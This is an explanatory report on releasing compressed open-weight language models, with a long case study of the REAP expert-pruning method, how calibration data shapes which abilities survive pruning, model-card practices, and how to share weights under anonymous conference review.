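# Releasing compressed open-weight language models: peer review, licences, hosting and safety

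## What a compressed checkpoint is and who handles it

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Compression makes such a model smaller, usually so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Research groups and companies publish many of the compressed versions they make. Each is a derivative model, made by changing the weights of a base model that another organisation trained.

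Open weights alone do not make a model open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed download logs from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that downloads of models without that information overtook downloads of fully open ones for the first time in 2025. A group that compresses a model therefore often has the weights but does not know what texts the model was trained on.

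Users download a checkpoint, the saved files that hold the model's weights and configuration (how many layers it has, how wide they are and what number format they use). The checkpoint comes with a model card, a web page where the publisher states the model's origin, licence, tests and limits.

A checkpoint's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8.03 billion weights at two bytes each, so it takes up 16.06 GB. Some tools count in units of 2^30 bytes and show this as 14.96. The model card for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights (*Kimi K3*), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. A desktop computer with 192 GB of memory could hold about an eighth of it.

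### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Whether the file shrinks depends on what sort of part goes.

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights anywhere in the model to zero. In June 2026 a Hugging Face user did this to Llama 3.1 8B with a common method called Wanda and published the result as *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Wanda unstructured_50* (2026). The run zeroed exactly half of the first attention matrix, or 8,388,608 of its 16,777,216 entries. It did the same to the other attention and feed-forward matrices in all 32 layers, and the whole job took 160 seconds. The file stayed the same size, about 16 GB for 8 billion weights, because the ordinary dense format stores a zero in two bytes like any other 16-bit number.

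A "sparse" array can be either a dense array with many zeros in it or an array in a special format that leaves the zeros out, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Only the special format saves space. *Library for utilization of compressed safetensors of neural network models* describes one such format, which uses one bit per weight to mark whether the weight is zero and stores full values only for the nonzero weights. When half the weights are zero, this averages nine bits per weight, compared with sixteen in the dense format. The uploader sadkins65 used this format for *llama1.1b_0.5_sparse_bitmask / model.safetensors*, which its name suggests is a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama with half its weights set to zero. The file is 1.37 GB, compared with about 2.2 GB in the dense format.

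A stricter variant, 2:4 pruning, zeroes two weights in every group of four. A dense file again stays the same size, but some graphics chips can skip zeros in this regular pattern, so the model runs faster.

Structured pruning removes entire layers of a model, or narrows every layer by deleting channels (rows and columns of the matrices), which leaves fewer numbers to store and multiply. The chip company NVIDIA applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B to make its Minitron models. One version has half the original layers, and the other has all of them, but each is narrower. Both versions need a little over half the original computation per pass.

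Expert pruning is the structured method for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built MiniMax-M2 with 230 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are used for any one token. It has 62 layers with 256 experts each, and the router picks eight per layer. The chip company Cerebras used a method called REAP to delete 76 experts from every layer and published the result as *MiniMax-M2-REAP-162B-A10B*. This removed 68 billion parameters, or about 14 million per expert, and left 162 billion. The active count stayed at about 10 billion because the router still picks eight experts per layer. Those experts have about 7 billion parameters across all 62 layers, and the rest of the 10 billion are in parts of the model that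 every token uses. Pruning therefore reduced memory by 30% but did not reduce the computation per token.

Experts can be deleted from a model without changing the ones that remain. In *Kimi-K2.5 · REAP-50% + INT4 W4A16*, kwanhee removed half the experts of an earlier Moonshot model, and the 192 left in each layer kept their original weights bit for bit. Any change in that model's behaviour therefore comes from the removal of the other experts.

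### Quantization and distillation

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. With four bits, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights that sets the spacing between levels. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". After pruning a model, developers often use distillation to repair it, with the original as the teacher. NVIDIA made the Minitron models this way.

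*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares the three approaches by running versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of chip. Its pruned versions come from SparseGPT, the other common pruning method besides Wanda. Sizes are in decimal gigabytes, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Version | Size (GB) | Tokens per second | GSM8K (%) |
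|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 16.1 | 41,498 | 76.8 |
| Half the weights zeroed | 16.1 | 42,440 | 36.9 |
| Two in every four zeroed | 16.1 | 72,531 | 9.3 |
| 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | 9.1 | 55,109 | 73.1 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 5.8 | 41,562 | 71.6 |
| Half the layers cut, then distilled | 9.1 | 78,606 | 30.0 |
| Layers narrowed, then distilled | 9.1 | 68,595 | 51.6 |

The 4-bit file is larger than a quarter of the original because quantization tools commonly leave some parts, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, at 16 bits, and the scaling factors also take up space. The methods differ as sharply in the time and memory they need as in the size of the files they produce. Von Rad and colleagues also timed Wanda, which needed 41 seconds and 16 GB of chip memory. They estimate 120 to 140 hours for the Minitron models, on hardware with 20,480 GB.

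Quantization looks like the obvious choice on these numbers, and its popularity has grown. Quantized models made up 1.1% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined for 2023 and 12.2% for 2025. Pruning is still useful because many large models are now released with few bits per weight, which leaves little room for further quantization. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, so making it much smaller means removing some of the weights. A volunteer group both pruned and quantized it in mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, keeping 160 of the 896 experts in each layer and cutting the weights to two bits. The result is 181 GB, which fits on an Apple machine with 192 GB of memory.

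### Calibration data

Most pruning methods decide which weights to remove by running a small set of sample texts, called calibration data, through the model and measuring its internal activity. Wanda gives each weight the score |W| × ‖X‖, where |W| is the weight's absolute size and ‖X‖ measures how large its inputs were across the samples, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. A weight whose inputs are small on the samples therefore gets a low score even if it matters for other kinds of text. SparseGPT estimates how much each removal would change a layer's output on the samples, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The sample is usually tiny. For the half-zeroed Llama of June 2026, the software chose about 3.5 billion weights to discard using 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, which came to at most 262,000 tokens.

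The choice of calibration texts can greatly affect which abilities a pruned model keeps, and the usual tests can miss this. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, repeatedly removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, changing only the 128 calibration passages. They then divided the pruned model's score on each test by the original's. With C4, the model kept 60.7% of its general language ability and 0.4% of its coding ability. With an even mix of general, commonsense, code and mathematics texts, it kept 59.7% of its general language ability and 52.3% of its coding ability. Yet the four calibration sets they compared differed by at most 2.85 points on an average of two commonsense tests, the kind of figure that pruning papers usually report. The choice of texts matters less when fewer weights are removed. Across all four abilities,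 the mix beat C4 by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and by 18.8 points at 60%.

*GRASPrune* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a structured method, with average accuracy ranging only from 0.594 to 0.621 as the calibration corpus changed. This is weak evidence that the choice of calibration text does not matter, because the average covers five tests of commonsense and school science and none of code or mathematics, where Xu and colleagues found the damage.

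Calibrating on better-chosen text can also recover some of what compression loses. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated on reasoning problems instead of C4, the 36.9% in the table rose to 55%. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, since their calibration set included GSM8K problems. The same change did not significantly help quantized models. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It found that, after heavy or patterned pruning, calibrating on reasoning text the models had generated themselves gave gains of 31% to 48% over C4.

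The effect can be drastic when experts are pruned, because each expert is a whole subnetwork. *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, warns that experts for topics missing from the calibration texts may score as irrelevant and be removed. This happened to *Kimi K3 REAP 224experts*, which keeps a quarter of Kimi K3's experts. Its publishers tell users to treat it as a model for English and code only. They say other languages "are not 'worse', they are broken", and blame their own calibration data. Pruning without calibration can also harm a model. In *Kimi-K3-pruned75*, mgoin removed three quarters of the experts without using any sample texts and told users to expect a large loss of quality.

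### From developer to user

Several parties handled MiniMax-M2 before it reached some of its users. MiniMax, the base developer, chose the training data, the design, the licence and the number format. It publishes the weights at one byte each, according to vLLM's *MiniMax M2*, and they need 220 GB of memory, according to its own *vllm deploy guide*. Once MiniMax uploaded the weights, it lost most of its control over them. Nobody can recall released weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses, and anyone can copy, change and share them on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this spread, together with tampering, as the defining challenge in managing open models. One of its suggestions is staged release, in which a developer first gives partial access and can still change its plans.

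Cerebras, the releasing group, decided how many experts to delete, which texts to calibrate on, what to test and what to write on the model card. It could not change what MiniMax had trained into the experts it kept, and it passed on MiniMax's modified MIT licence. On the card, Cerebras reports tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, but none of safety. The releasing group alone decides how frank its card is. For example, runrunway opens the card for *Kimi-K3-REAP-384experts* with the warning "This is not Kimi K3", says that nobody has benchmarked the checkpoint, and tells readers to assume that the original's published scores do not hold.

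Cao then repackaged the Cerebras files as *MiniMax-M2-REAP-162B-A10B AWQ*, quantizing them to four bits with a different calibration set and reducing the memory they need from 152.1 GB to 86.6 GB. A repackager controls the format and the rounding, but not which experts have already been removed. Cao tested the new file only for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it hardly changed. Below that result, the page reproduces Cerebras' card with its full table of benchmarks, so the coding scores there belong to a different, larger file. Three organisations that specialise in this kind of work accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the data of Longpre and colleagues.

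Hugging Face, the hosting platform, can remove its own copy of a checkpoint or let publishers "gate" it, so that users must accept conditions or give their details before they download it. It has no control over copies people have already downloaded. Users decide what to use the model for and can alter it again, including by removing its safeguards. They mostly cannot check how it was made, because they cannot see MiniMax's training data and Cerebras did not name its calibration texts on the model card. Unless they run their own tests, they have to rely on the card.

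### Questions a release raises

Before a group publishes a paper and the model it has compressed, it has to find out what the paper's reviewers may see, because many conferences review papers anonymously and a download page normally carries its owner's name. The group also has to work out which licence applies to weights that are partly its own work and mostly somebody else's.

Users need to be able to tell what a file is. Hugging Face lists the half-zeroed Llama as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model under "Finetuned", although the model's card describes only pruning. Users also need to know whether the model still refuses the requests that the original refused, and good benchmark scores do not show this. Von Rad and colleagues examined 17 pairings of model and compression method and found almost no correlation between how much performance a model kept and how much safety it kept (−0.04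 on a scale from −1 to 1). If a file that MiniMax trained, Cerebras cut, Cao rounded and Hugging Face served causes harm, it is not at all clear which of them should be held responsible.

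## An expert-pruning release from paper to public files: REAP

REAP (Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning) is the method Cerebras used to shrink MiniMax-M2. Researchers at Cerebras and the University of Calgary introduced it in October 2025 with a paper, a code repository and two pruned versions of a coding model. The release carried their names while the paper was still under anonymous review at ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2026.

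Developers can shrink a mixture-of-experts model by pruning, which deletes some of the experts, or by merging, which averages the weights of several experts into one. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning did better on most tasks where the model has to write something itself, such as code, solutions to mathematics problems and stories. Earlier papers had found that merging worked better, but they measured perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, and in a multiple-choice test the model only has to rate answers it is given.

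### How REAP chooses which experts to delete

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the experts that the router picked, each multiplied by a weight:

h(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · fₖ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token at that point in the model, fₖ(x) is the output of expert k, and gₖ(x) is the router's weight for that expert. The weight is zero for every expert the router did not pick.

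Deleting expert j removes the term gⱼ(x) · fⱼ(x) from this sum. It also raises the other weights a little, because the router rescales them, but Lasby and colleagues ignore this on the assumption that an expert worth deleting has a small weight anyway. The score of an expert is then the average size of the term that would disappear:

Sⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) · Σ gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖

The sum runs over the Nⱼ calibration tokens that the router sent to expert j, and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the length of the output vector. REAP removes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

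This example uses three invented experts and a calibration text of 1,000 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's weight and output length stay the same across all the tokens it receives.

| Expert | Tokens received | Router weight | Output length | REAP score | Sum over all its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a generalist | 400 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| B, busy but weak | 300 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 60 |
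| C, a specialist | 10 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 | 18 |

REAP deletes B. Two older pruning methods would delete C. One counts the tokens each expert received, and C has the fewest. The other, expert activation norm (EAN), adds up the output lengths over all of an expert's tokens, which gives 2,000 for A, 600 for B and 60 for C. REAP divides by the number of tokens an expert received, so C's low token count doesn't lower its score.

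REAP accepts small errors on many tokens to avoid large errors on a few. Deleting C would remove the least output over the whole text (18, against 60 for B), but the loss would fall on just ten tokens. If those were the only ten in some programming language, the model might no longer be able to write in that language.

The protection depends on the calibration text. If the text had contained nothing in C's specialty, C might have received only a few tokens, with a weight of 0.05 and an output length of 3. C's score would then have been 0.15, and REAP would have deleted C instead of B.

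### The argument against merging

Cerebras' announcement, *REAP* (2025), uses an example to explain the case against merging experts. A router might mix 70% of expert A with 30% of expert B for one token and 40% of A with 60% of B for the next. A merged expert is a fixed blend, so it cannot match both.

The paper puts this into a theorem about two experts. Let a and b be the router's weights for A and B on a given token, let r = a/(a + b) be A's share, and let D be the size of the difference between the two experts' outputs. The merging methods in the paper replace A and B with one expert and give it the combined weight a + b. If its output is a fixed blend of A's and B's outputs, the best blend uses the average of r, and the mean squared error that remains is

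E[(a + b)²] · Var(r) · D²

E stands for the average over tokens and Var for the variance. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the experts in the same proportions or if the experts do the same thing. For pruning, Lasby and colleagues suppose that B is removed and A takes over its weight, which gives an error of E[b² · D²], a formula that does not include the variance of r. They conclude that pruning does better than merging when the router's proportions vary a lot and B's weight is small on average.

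The formulas do not support that conclusion, because the theorem shows only that merging leaves an error, not that pruning leaves a smaller one. Pruning B and giving its weight to A is the same as merging the two with a blend of 100% A, so its error can never be lower than that of the best blend. In Cerebras' example, if the combined weight is 1 and the two kinds of token are equally common, the best blend is 55% A and 45% B, with an error of 0.0225 · D². Pruning B leaves an error of 0.225 · D², ten times as much.

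The theorem also simplifies merging and pruning. It assumes that the router's proportions are independent of what the experts compute. It blends the experts' outputs, whereas real merging software averages their weights, which can produce an output unlike that of any original expert. After real pruning, the router replaces B with the best remaining expert it had not already picked, so A does not simply inherit B's proportion.

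The better evidence against merging comes from measurements of real merged models. Lasby and colleagues found that the weights of experts grouped for merging were much further apart than a model's weights move during fine-tuning. One merging method, HC-SMoE, left many experts unmerged and put the rest into a few groups of tens of experts each. In the last layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, merging shrank the spread of the experts' average outputs by a factor of nearly 100, while the experts that remained after pruning were still spread across the original range.

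The conference version of *REAP the Experts* is more careful in its claim about merging. The preprint's abstract says "We prove that merging introduces an irreducible error", while the ICLR abstract claims to demonstrate such an error in "existing merging techniques".

### Results on seven models

The experiments covered seven models with between 8 and 384 experts per layer, ranging in size from ERNIE-4.5-21B, with 21.9 billion parameters, to Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with just over a trillion. The researchers removed 25% or 50% of the experts and did not retrain the models afterwards. They calibrated the five smaller models on 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, and the two largest on 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens, including code exercises, function calls and records of AI agents repairing software.

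Across the five smaller models, REAP reduced coding scores by an average of 2.8% with a quarter of the experts removed and 8.0% with half removed. At the same levels of compression, both merging methods reduced them by more than 5% and more than 20%. For Qwen3-30B with half its experts, the coding average fell from 0.558 to 0.541 with REAP, and to 0.397 and 0.364 with the two merging methods. On multiple-choice questions, the merging method HC-SMoE did about as well as REAP, which fits the earlier papers' preference for merging.

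REAP did not perform best in every test. When the researchers used it to remove a quarter of the experts from Meta's Llama-4-Scout, the model's average coding score fell from 0.522 to 0.473, compared with 0.517 for EAN and 0.511 for one of the merging methods. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) describes the existing scoring rules as largely heuristic, with none of them best for every purpose.

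Lasby and colleagues call the compression "near-lossless" for the two largest models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, even with half the experts removed. They do not say how small a loss must be to count as near-lossless. The table gives their scores for REAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and test | Original | 25% removed | 50% removed | Share kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B: writing code | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.644 | 98% |
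| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 97% |
| Tool use, overall | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.674 | 98% |
| Tool use, multi-turn | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.371 | 98% |
| Multiple choice | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.692 | 92% |
| Kimi-K2: writing code | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.646 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.554 | 0.580 | 0.576 | 104% |
| Tool use, overall | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.564 | 85% |
| Tool use, multi-turn | 0.355 | 0.263 | 0.164 | 46% |
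| Multiple choice | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.643 | 82% |

The phrase is fair for coding. On the 500 real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder solved nine fewer after losing half its experts, and Kimi-K2 solved eleven more. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, especially as the researchers ran the test once per model.

On tool use, the "near-lossless" claim holds for Qwen3-Coder but fails for Kimi-K2. The multi-turn test measures whether a model calls software functions correctly over several exchanges with a user. Kimi-K2's score fell by a quarter when REAP removed 25% of its experts, and by more than half when it removed 50%. EAN caused a similar fall at 50% (to 0.173), so the problem is not unique to REAP's way of scoring experts, although at 25% EAN kept the score at 0.335. The preprint's abstract applies "near-lossless" to "code generation and tool-calling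 tasks", while the ICLR abstract applies it only to code generation.

The multiple-choice losses are worse than they look, because guessing already earns points. Of the eight tests in the average, five have mostly four options and three have two, so random answers would score about 0.34. Qwen3-Coder lost 14% of its score above that level, and Kimi-K2 lost 31%. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.850 to 0.696. The pruned model has lost a good deal of general knowledge, though a company that wants a coding assistant may not mind.

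Pruning can also make a model less reliable while barely changing its average score. Lasby and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder as a simulated customer-service agent and ran each task three times. Removing half the experts lowered the average success rate on telephone-company tasks only from 0.500 to 0.471, but the share of tasks completed all three times fell from 0.325 to 0.263.

### Calibration on web text

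All the results so far come from models that the researchers calibrated on code or other material close to the tests. When they calibrated the smaller models on web pages from C4, coding scores fell sharply. Qwen3-30B with half its experts scored 0.217 instead of 0.541. ERNIE-4.5-21B originally scored 0.523. With a quarter of its experts removed, it scored 0.512 when calibrated on code but only 0.133 when calibrated on C4. With half removed and C4 calibration, it scored 0.008.

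Multiple-choice tests would not have revealed this. The ERNIE model that had lost three quarters of its coding ability still scored 0.694 on them, compared with 0.721 for the original. It also scored higher than the version calibrated on code.

Calibrating on C4 also reversed the ranking of the methods in some cases. With half as many experts, Qwen3-30B scored 0.449 on coding when merged with HC-SMoE, about twice the 0.217 it scored when pruned with REAP. Pruning's advantage over merging therefore depends partly on how closely the calibration text resembles the intended use.

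### Pruning and quantization together

To make a model moderately smaller, rounding its weights works better than deleting experts with REAP. When Lasby and colleagues rounded Qwen3-30B to four bits and kept all its experts, it took up about a quarter of the space and scored 80.5 on a set of coding tests, against the original's 81.4. Deleting half the experts and keeping 16-bit weights gave a file twice as large as the 4-bit one and a score of 78.0.

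Pruning becomes useful when a model quantized to four bits is still too large. A four-bit model with half its experts removed took up an eighth of the original space and scored 77.6, while quantizing the full model to two bits gave a file of the same size and a score of 28.6. Pruning also combines easily with quantization because it leaves the remaining experts' weights and scaling factors unchanged. Merging experts changes the weights, so they have to be quantized again. The two largest models in the paper were already quantized when the researchers pruned them.

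### What Cerebras published

The code is in Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues' repository *Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP)* (2025). One command prunes a model. The user chooses the model, the scoring method, the share of experts to remove, the calibration data and the random seed. The user can also run five groups of tests, none of which covers safety: multiple choice, two kinds of coding test, mathematics and creative writing. The README still has the older claim of near-lossless tool calling.

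Cerebras first released two checkpoints of Qwen3-Coder-480B, with 25% and 50% of its experts removed. Its REAP collection on Hugging Face later listed 30 checkpoints made from 12 base models, with update dates from 14 October 2025 to 25 February 2026. Several pruned models appear in two number formats. The collection includes only two of the paper's seven models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-4.5-Air. It does not include Kimi-K2, the trillion-parameter model that the announcement's title refers to, so anyone who wants to examine the pruned version's loss of multi-turn tool use has to repeat the pruning.

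The card for the pruned MiniMax-M2 has eight scores, which Cerebras gives for three degrees of pruning:

| Test | Original | 25% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 87.6 | 88.1 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 73.0 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 76.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
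| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| τ²-bench, telecom (customer service) | 59.1 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 55.3 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 62.6 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |

The scores for code and tool use mostly fall as more experts are removed, while the mathematics scores rise and fall. The model with a quarter of its experts removed solved two more AIME25 problems than the original, but AIME25 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so small gains and losses on it mean very little.

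The card has no safety tests and no results for general knowledge, languages other than English or ordinary conversation. Cerebras's claim that the model "Retains all core functionalities" therefore goes well beyond the eight tests. Kimi-K2's results give a specific reason for caution, since it kept its coding ability while a different ability fell by half.

The wording comes from a template. The same bullet points, including "near-lossless", appear on the cards for *GLM 4.5 Air REAP 82B A12B* and Cerebras' *Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B*. On the Qwen card, Cerebras compares the pruned model with "the full 25B model", but the original has 30 billion parameters and only the pruned version has 25 billion. Unlike the MiniMax-M2 card, the Qwen card names the calibration data, a mixture of code exercises, function calls and software-repair records. It gives twelve scores, again all for coding and tool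 use.

The missing calibration data for MiniMax-M2 is in the paper's appendix. For reasoning models, Lasby and colleagues added worked solutions in code, mathematics and science to the usual mixture, none of which is general conversation. They did include conversations and multilingual text when they pruned Kimi-Linear-48B, so the choice of data varied between releases.

The paper ends with an ethics statement. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that REAP could make it easier to deploy models for malicious purposes, since it lets people run large models on modest hardware. They also say that the pruned models may inherit unfair biases from the originals, and that they "make no attempt in this work to mitigate these potential biases." They foresee no direct ethical concerns beyond those that already come with large language models.

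The paper's own results cast doubt on the statement's view that pruning passes a model's faults along unchanged. REAP deletes experts that contributed little to the calibration text, and when calibrated on C4 it removed most of a model's coding ability while leaving its multiple-choice scores almost intact. It could in principle change a model's biases or refusals just as unevenly, but the paper reports no experiments on either. The MiniMax-M2 card omits the warning about malicious use.

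### REAP in other people's hands

Other developers soon built REAP into their own tools. The makers of vLLM added it to LLM Compressor, their program for shrinking models. LLM Compressor can run the calibration once, save every expert's score in a report, and then delete experts directly from the stored files without loading the model into memory. Users can therefore try several sizes without repeating the calibration.

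vLLM also tested the method on two models, using 512 chat conversations for calibration and a cleaned-up set of grade-school mathematics problems as the test. Qwen3-30B solved 96.7% of the problems before pruning and 96.5% with half its experts gone. Moonlight-16B, a smaller model from Moonshot, fell from 83.3% to 66.4% with a quarter gone and to 14.1% with half gone. The developers conclude that REAP works only as far as the original model's experts are redundant. Nobody can read that off a model's size or its number of experts, so a good result on one model says little about the next.

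The developer OpenMOSE ran into this problem with GLM-5.3-Flash, a 321-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenMOSE's *GLM-5.3-Flash-REAP-250B-A18B* reports that the model has 12,096 experts across 42 layers, and that a calibration run of 2.1 million tokens used all of them. Z.ai had trained the router to spread tokens evenly, so there were no idle experts to remove.

OpenMOSE first calibrated on multilingual chat alone and kept 224 of the 288 experts per layer. The pruned model lost most of its coding ability. OpenMOSE then calibrated on code alone and kept 208. That model could still code but could no longer write Japanese, because no Japanese text had reached the experts that handled it, so their scores were close to zero. Using eight times as much chat data changed only 8% of the selection.

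Mixing chat and code in one calibration set did not fully solve the problem either. REAP averages an expert's contribution over all the tokens it receives, so a coding expert that also receives many chat tokens with low weights gets a mediocre score. OpenMOSE instead scored and ranked the experts separately on chat and on code, then gave each expert the better of its two ranks so that an expert important for either purpose could stay. The final model keeps 228 experts per layer, which reduces the file from 328 GB to 265 GB.

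This approach limits how small the model can get. In each layer, the 224 most important experts for chat and the 224 for code together include about 251 different experts, more than the 228 that OpenMOSE kept. Each further language or skill the publisher wants to protect would add more.

OpenMOSE compared the pruned model's predictions with the original's on about 130,000 tokens of new text. The two models agreed on the most likely next token 86% of the time, and perplexity rose by 2.8%. OpenMOSE warns that such figures understate the damage, since errors build up over a long answer. The version that could no longer code had scored only about 26% worse than a code-aware version on a layer-by-layer measure. The card's only evidence of the model's abilities is the developer's impression that it is usable for coding, multilingual chat and Japanese. The card reports no standard benchmarks yet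 and no safety test. The release includes a log of every expert's score and a list of those kept, so others can check or reuse the selection.

Some later releases come with much less. AlphaNeural hosts a copy of the model card for a Qwen3.5-35B model from which a user called 0xSero removed 20% of the experts. The calibration set was 1,000 samples of code, mathematics and science. If other models behave like GLM-5.3-Flash, calibrating on that mixture may make the model worse at conversation and other languages. In *REAM*, JackBinary converted the REAP code to a newer merging method and warns that the result is "not recommended for use until I test it more".

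The web-hosting company Hostinger ran the most thorough outside test of REAP. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compressed two 30-billion-parameter models with LLM Compressor, calibrated them on the company's own conversations with users, and tested them on five tasks that its products perform. They compared REAP with REAM, which merges experts without adding up their router weights, so the REAP paper's theorem about merging does not apply to it. REAP was still significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and REAM in two. REAM's developers had reported slightly better results for REAM than for REAP on written tasks with a quarter fewer experts, using the best of ten calibration mixtures.

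Hostinger's results also show that how "near-lossless" REAP is depends on the task. After REAP removed a quarter of its experts, Qwen3-30B sorted products into categories and wrote marketing emails about as well as before. But the share of its short web domain descriptions that passed Hostinger's automatic quality check fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. With half removed, that share fell to 71.3%, and the average score for the emails dropped from 70.2 to 45.2 out of 100. The model with half its experts removed still kept 99% of its original score on the three tasks that needed only a label or a name.

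Most of the compressed models' failures on emails were problems of form, such as broken data formats, layouts that did not work on a phone and text that ran on without stopping. Many of the bad domain descriptions in languages other than English began with the prompt's English phrase "This domain is". English made up at least 68% of the calibration text.

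## Sharing weights during anonymous peer review: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences, use double-blind review, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. If a group submits a paper on a pruned model and wants reviewers to try the model, it has to share many gigabytes of files without revealing whose they are.

None of the three conferences requires authors to share weights or reviewers to open the extra files authors submit. But ICML considers reproducibility and code availability when deciding whether to accept a paper, and NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code to help reviewers assess the work.

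### Rules for files and links

All three conferences handle papers through the OpenReview website. The table compares their latest complete rules: NeurIPS 2026, ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027. The ICLR 2027 rules apply to papers now under review.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra files | One ZIP file of up to 100 MB | ZIP file or PDF | Uploaded by the same deadline as the paper |
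| Links sent with the paper | Must allow anonymous browsing | Anonymous GitHub repository, on a branch that stays unchanged after the deadline | Anonymous repository |
| Links in replies to reviewers | Only if reviewers ask for code, and then through the area chair | No identifying or shortened links | Anonymous repository, in a comment that only reviewers and area chairs can read |
| Public after acceptance | Paper, reviews and discussion | Final paper, original paper and extra files, reviews and discussion | Paper, code, reviews and discussion |
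| Public after rejection | Paper, if the authors agree | Nothing | Paper and reviews, with the authors' names |

An area chair is the person who weighs the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision.

NeurIPS and ICLR reject a paper without review if the paper or its supplementary files reveal an author's name. NeurIPS also applies this rule to anything the paper links to, and makes the authors responsible for ensuring that reviewers can browse it anonymously. ICML rejects papers that reveal their authors, even implicitly.

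The conferences differ most in what they publish after review. ICLR makes submissions public whether or not it accepts them. Authors who withdraw after the deadline cannot delete their paper, and ICLR adds their names to it immediately. Code in the ZIP file or at a link in the paper also becomes public, so authors who want to show code only to reviewers have to wait for the discussion period and post the link in a restricted comment. ICLR is due to announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026 and will then add authors' names to every submission.

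Reviewers must keep submissions confidential in the meantime. At NeurIPS, they may use submitted code only for the review, and may not share it with anyone or enter it into a language model that the conference has not approved. They may use a paper's ideas, code or results in their own work only once these are public and the author has given permission. ICML also forbids reviewers to distribute submitted code or use it for anything but the review. However, one of the two policies in ICML's *LLM Policy* allows reviewers to enter a submission into a language model that meets privacy requirements.

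At NeurIPS and ICML, these duties protect a model in a ZIP file better than one on a public website. During the review, only the people handling the paper can open the ZIP file, and all of them have accepted the rules. ICLR makes the ZIP file public, so authors there get similar protection only for a link in a restricted comment. Anyone who finds an open download page can take the weights, and the conference cannot enforce its rules on people outside the review.

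### Sending a list instead of a model

NeurIPS allows 100 MB, enough for 50 million weights at two bytes each, or 0.6% of Llama 3.1 8B. Cerebras's pruned version of MiniMax-M2 needs 152.1 GB, about 1,500 times the limit.

A reviewer can get the original model from its developer, however, so the authors need to send only what they changed. If they deleted whole experts and left everything else alone, a list of the deleted experts is enough. MiniMax-M2 has 62 layers of 256 experts, and one bit per expert can record whether it stays:

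62 × 256 = 15,872 bits = 1,984 bytes

That is about 2 KB. To rebuild the pruned model, a short script deletes the matrices of every expert on the list, along with the router's entry for each one so that the router cannot pick a deleted expert. It then renumbers the remaining experts and writes the new count into the configuration file. The result matches the authors' model bit for bit, provided that the reviewer starts from exactly the same version of the original, so the authors have to name that version. They can also add a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) so that the reviewer can confirm the match.

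The method also works when the original is already quantized, as the two largest models in the REAP paper were. OpenMOSE published a list of this kind with its pruned GLM-5.3-Flash, but for users rather than reviewers.

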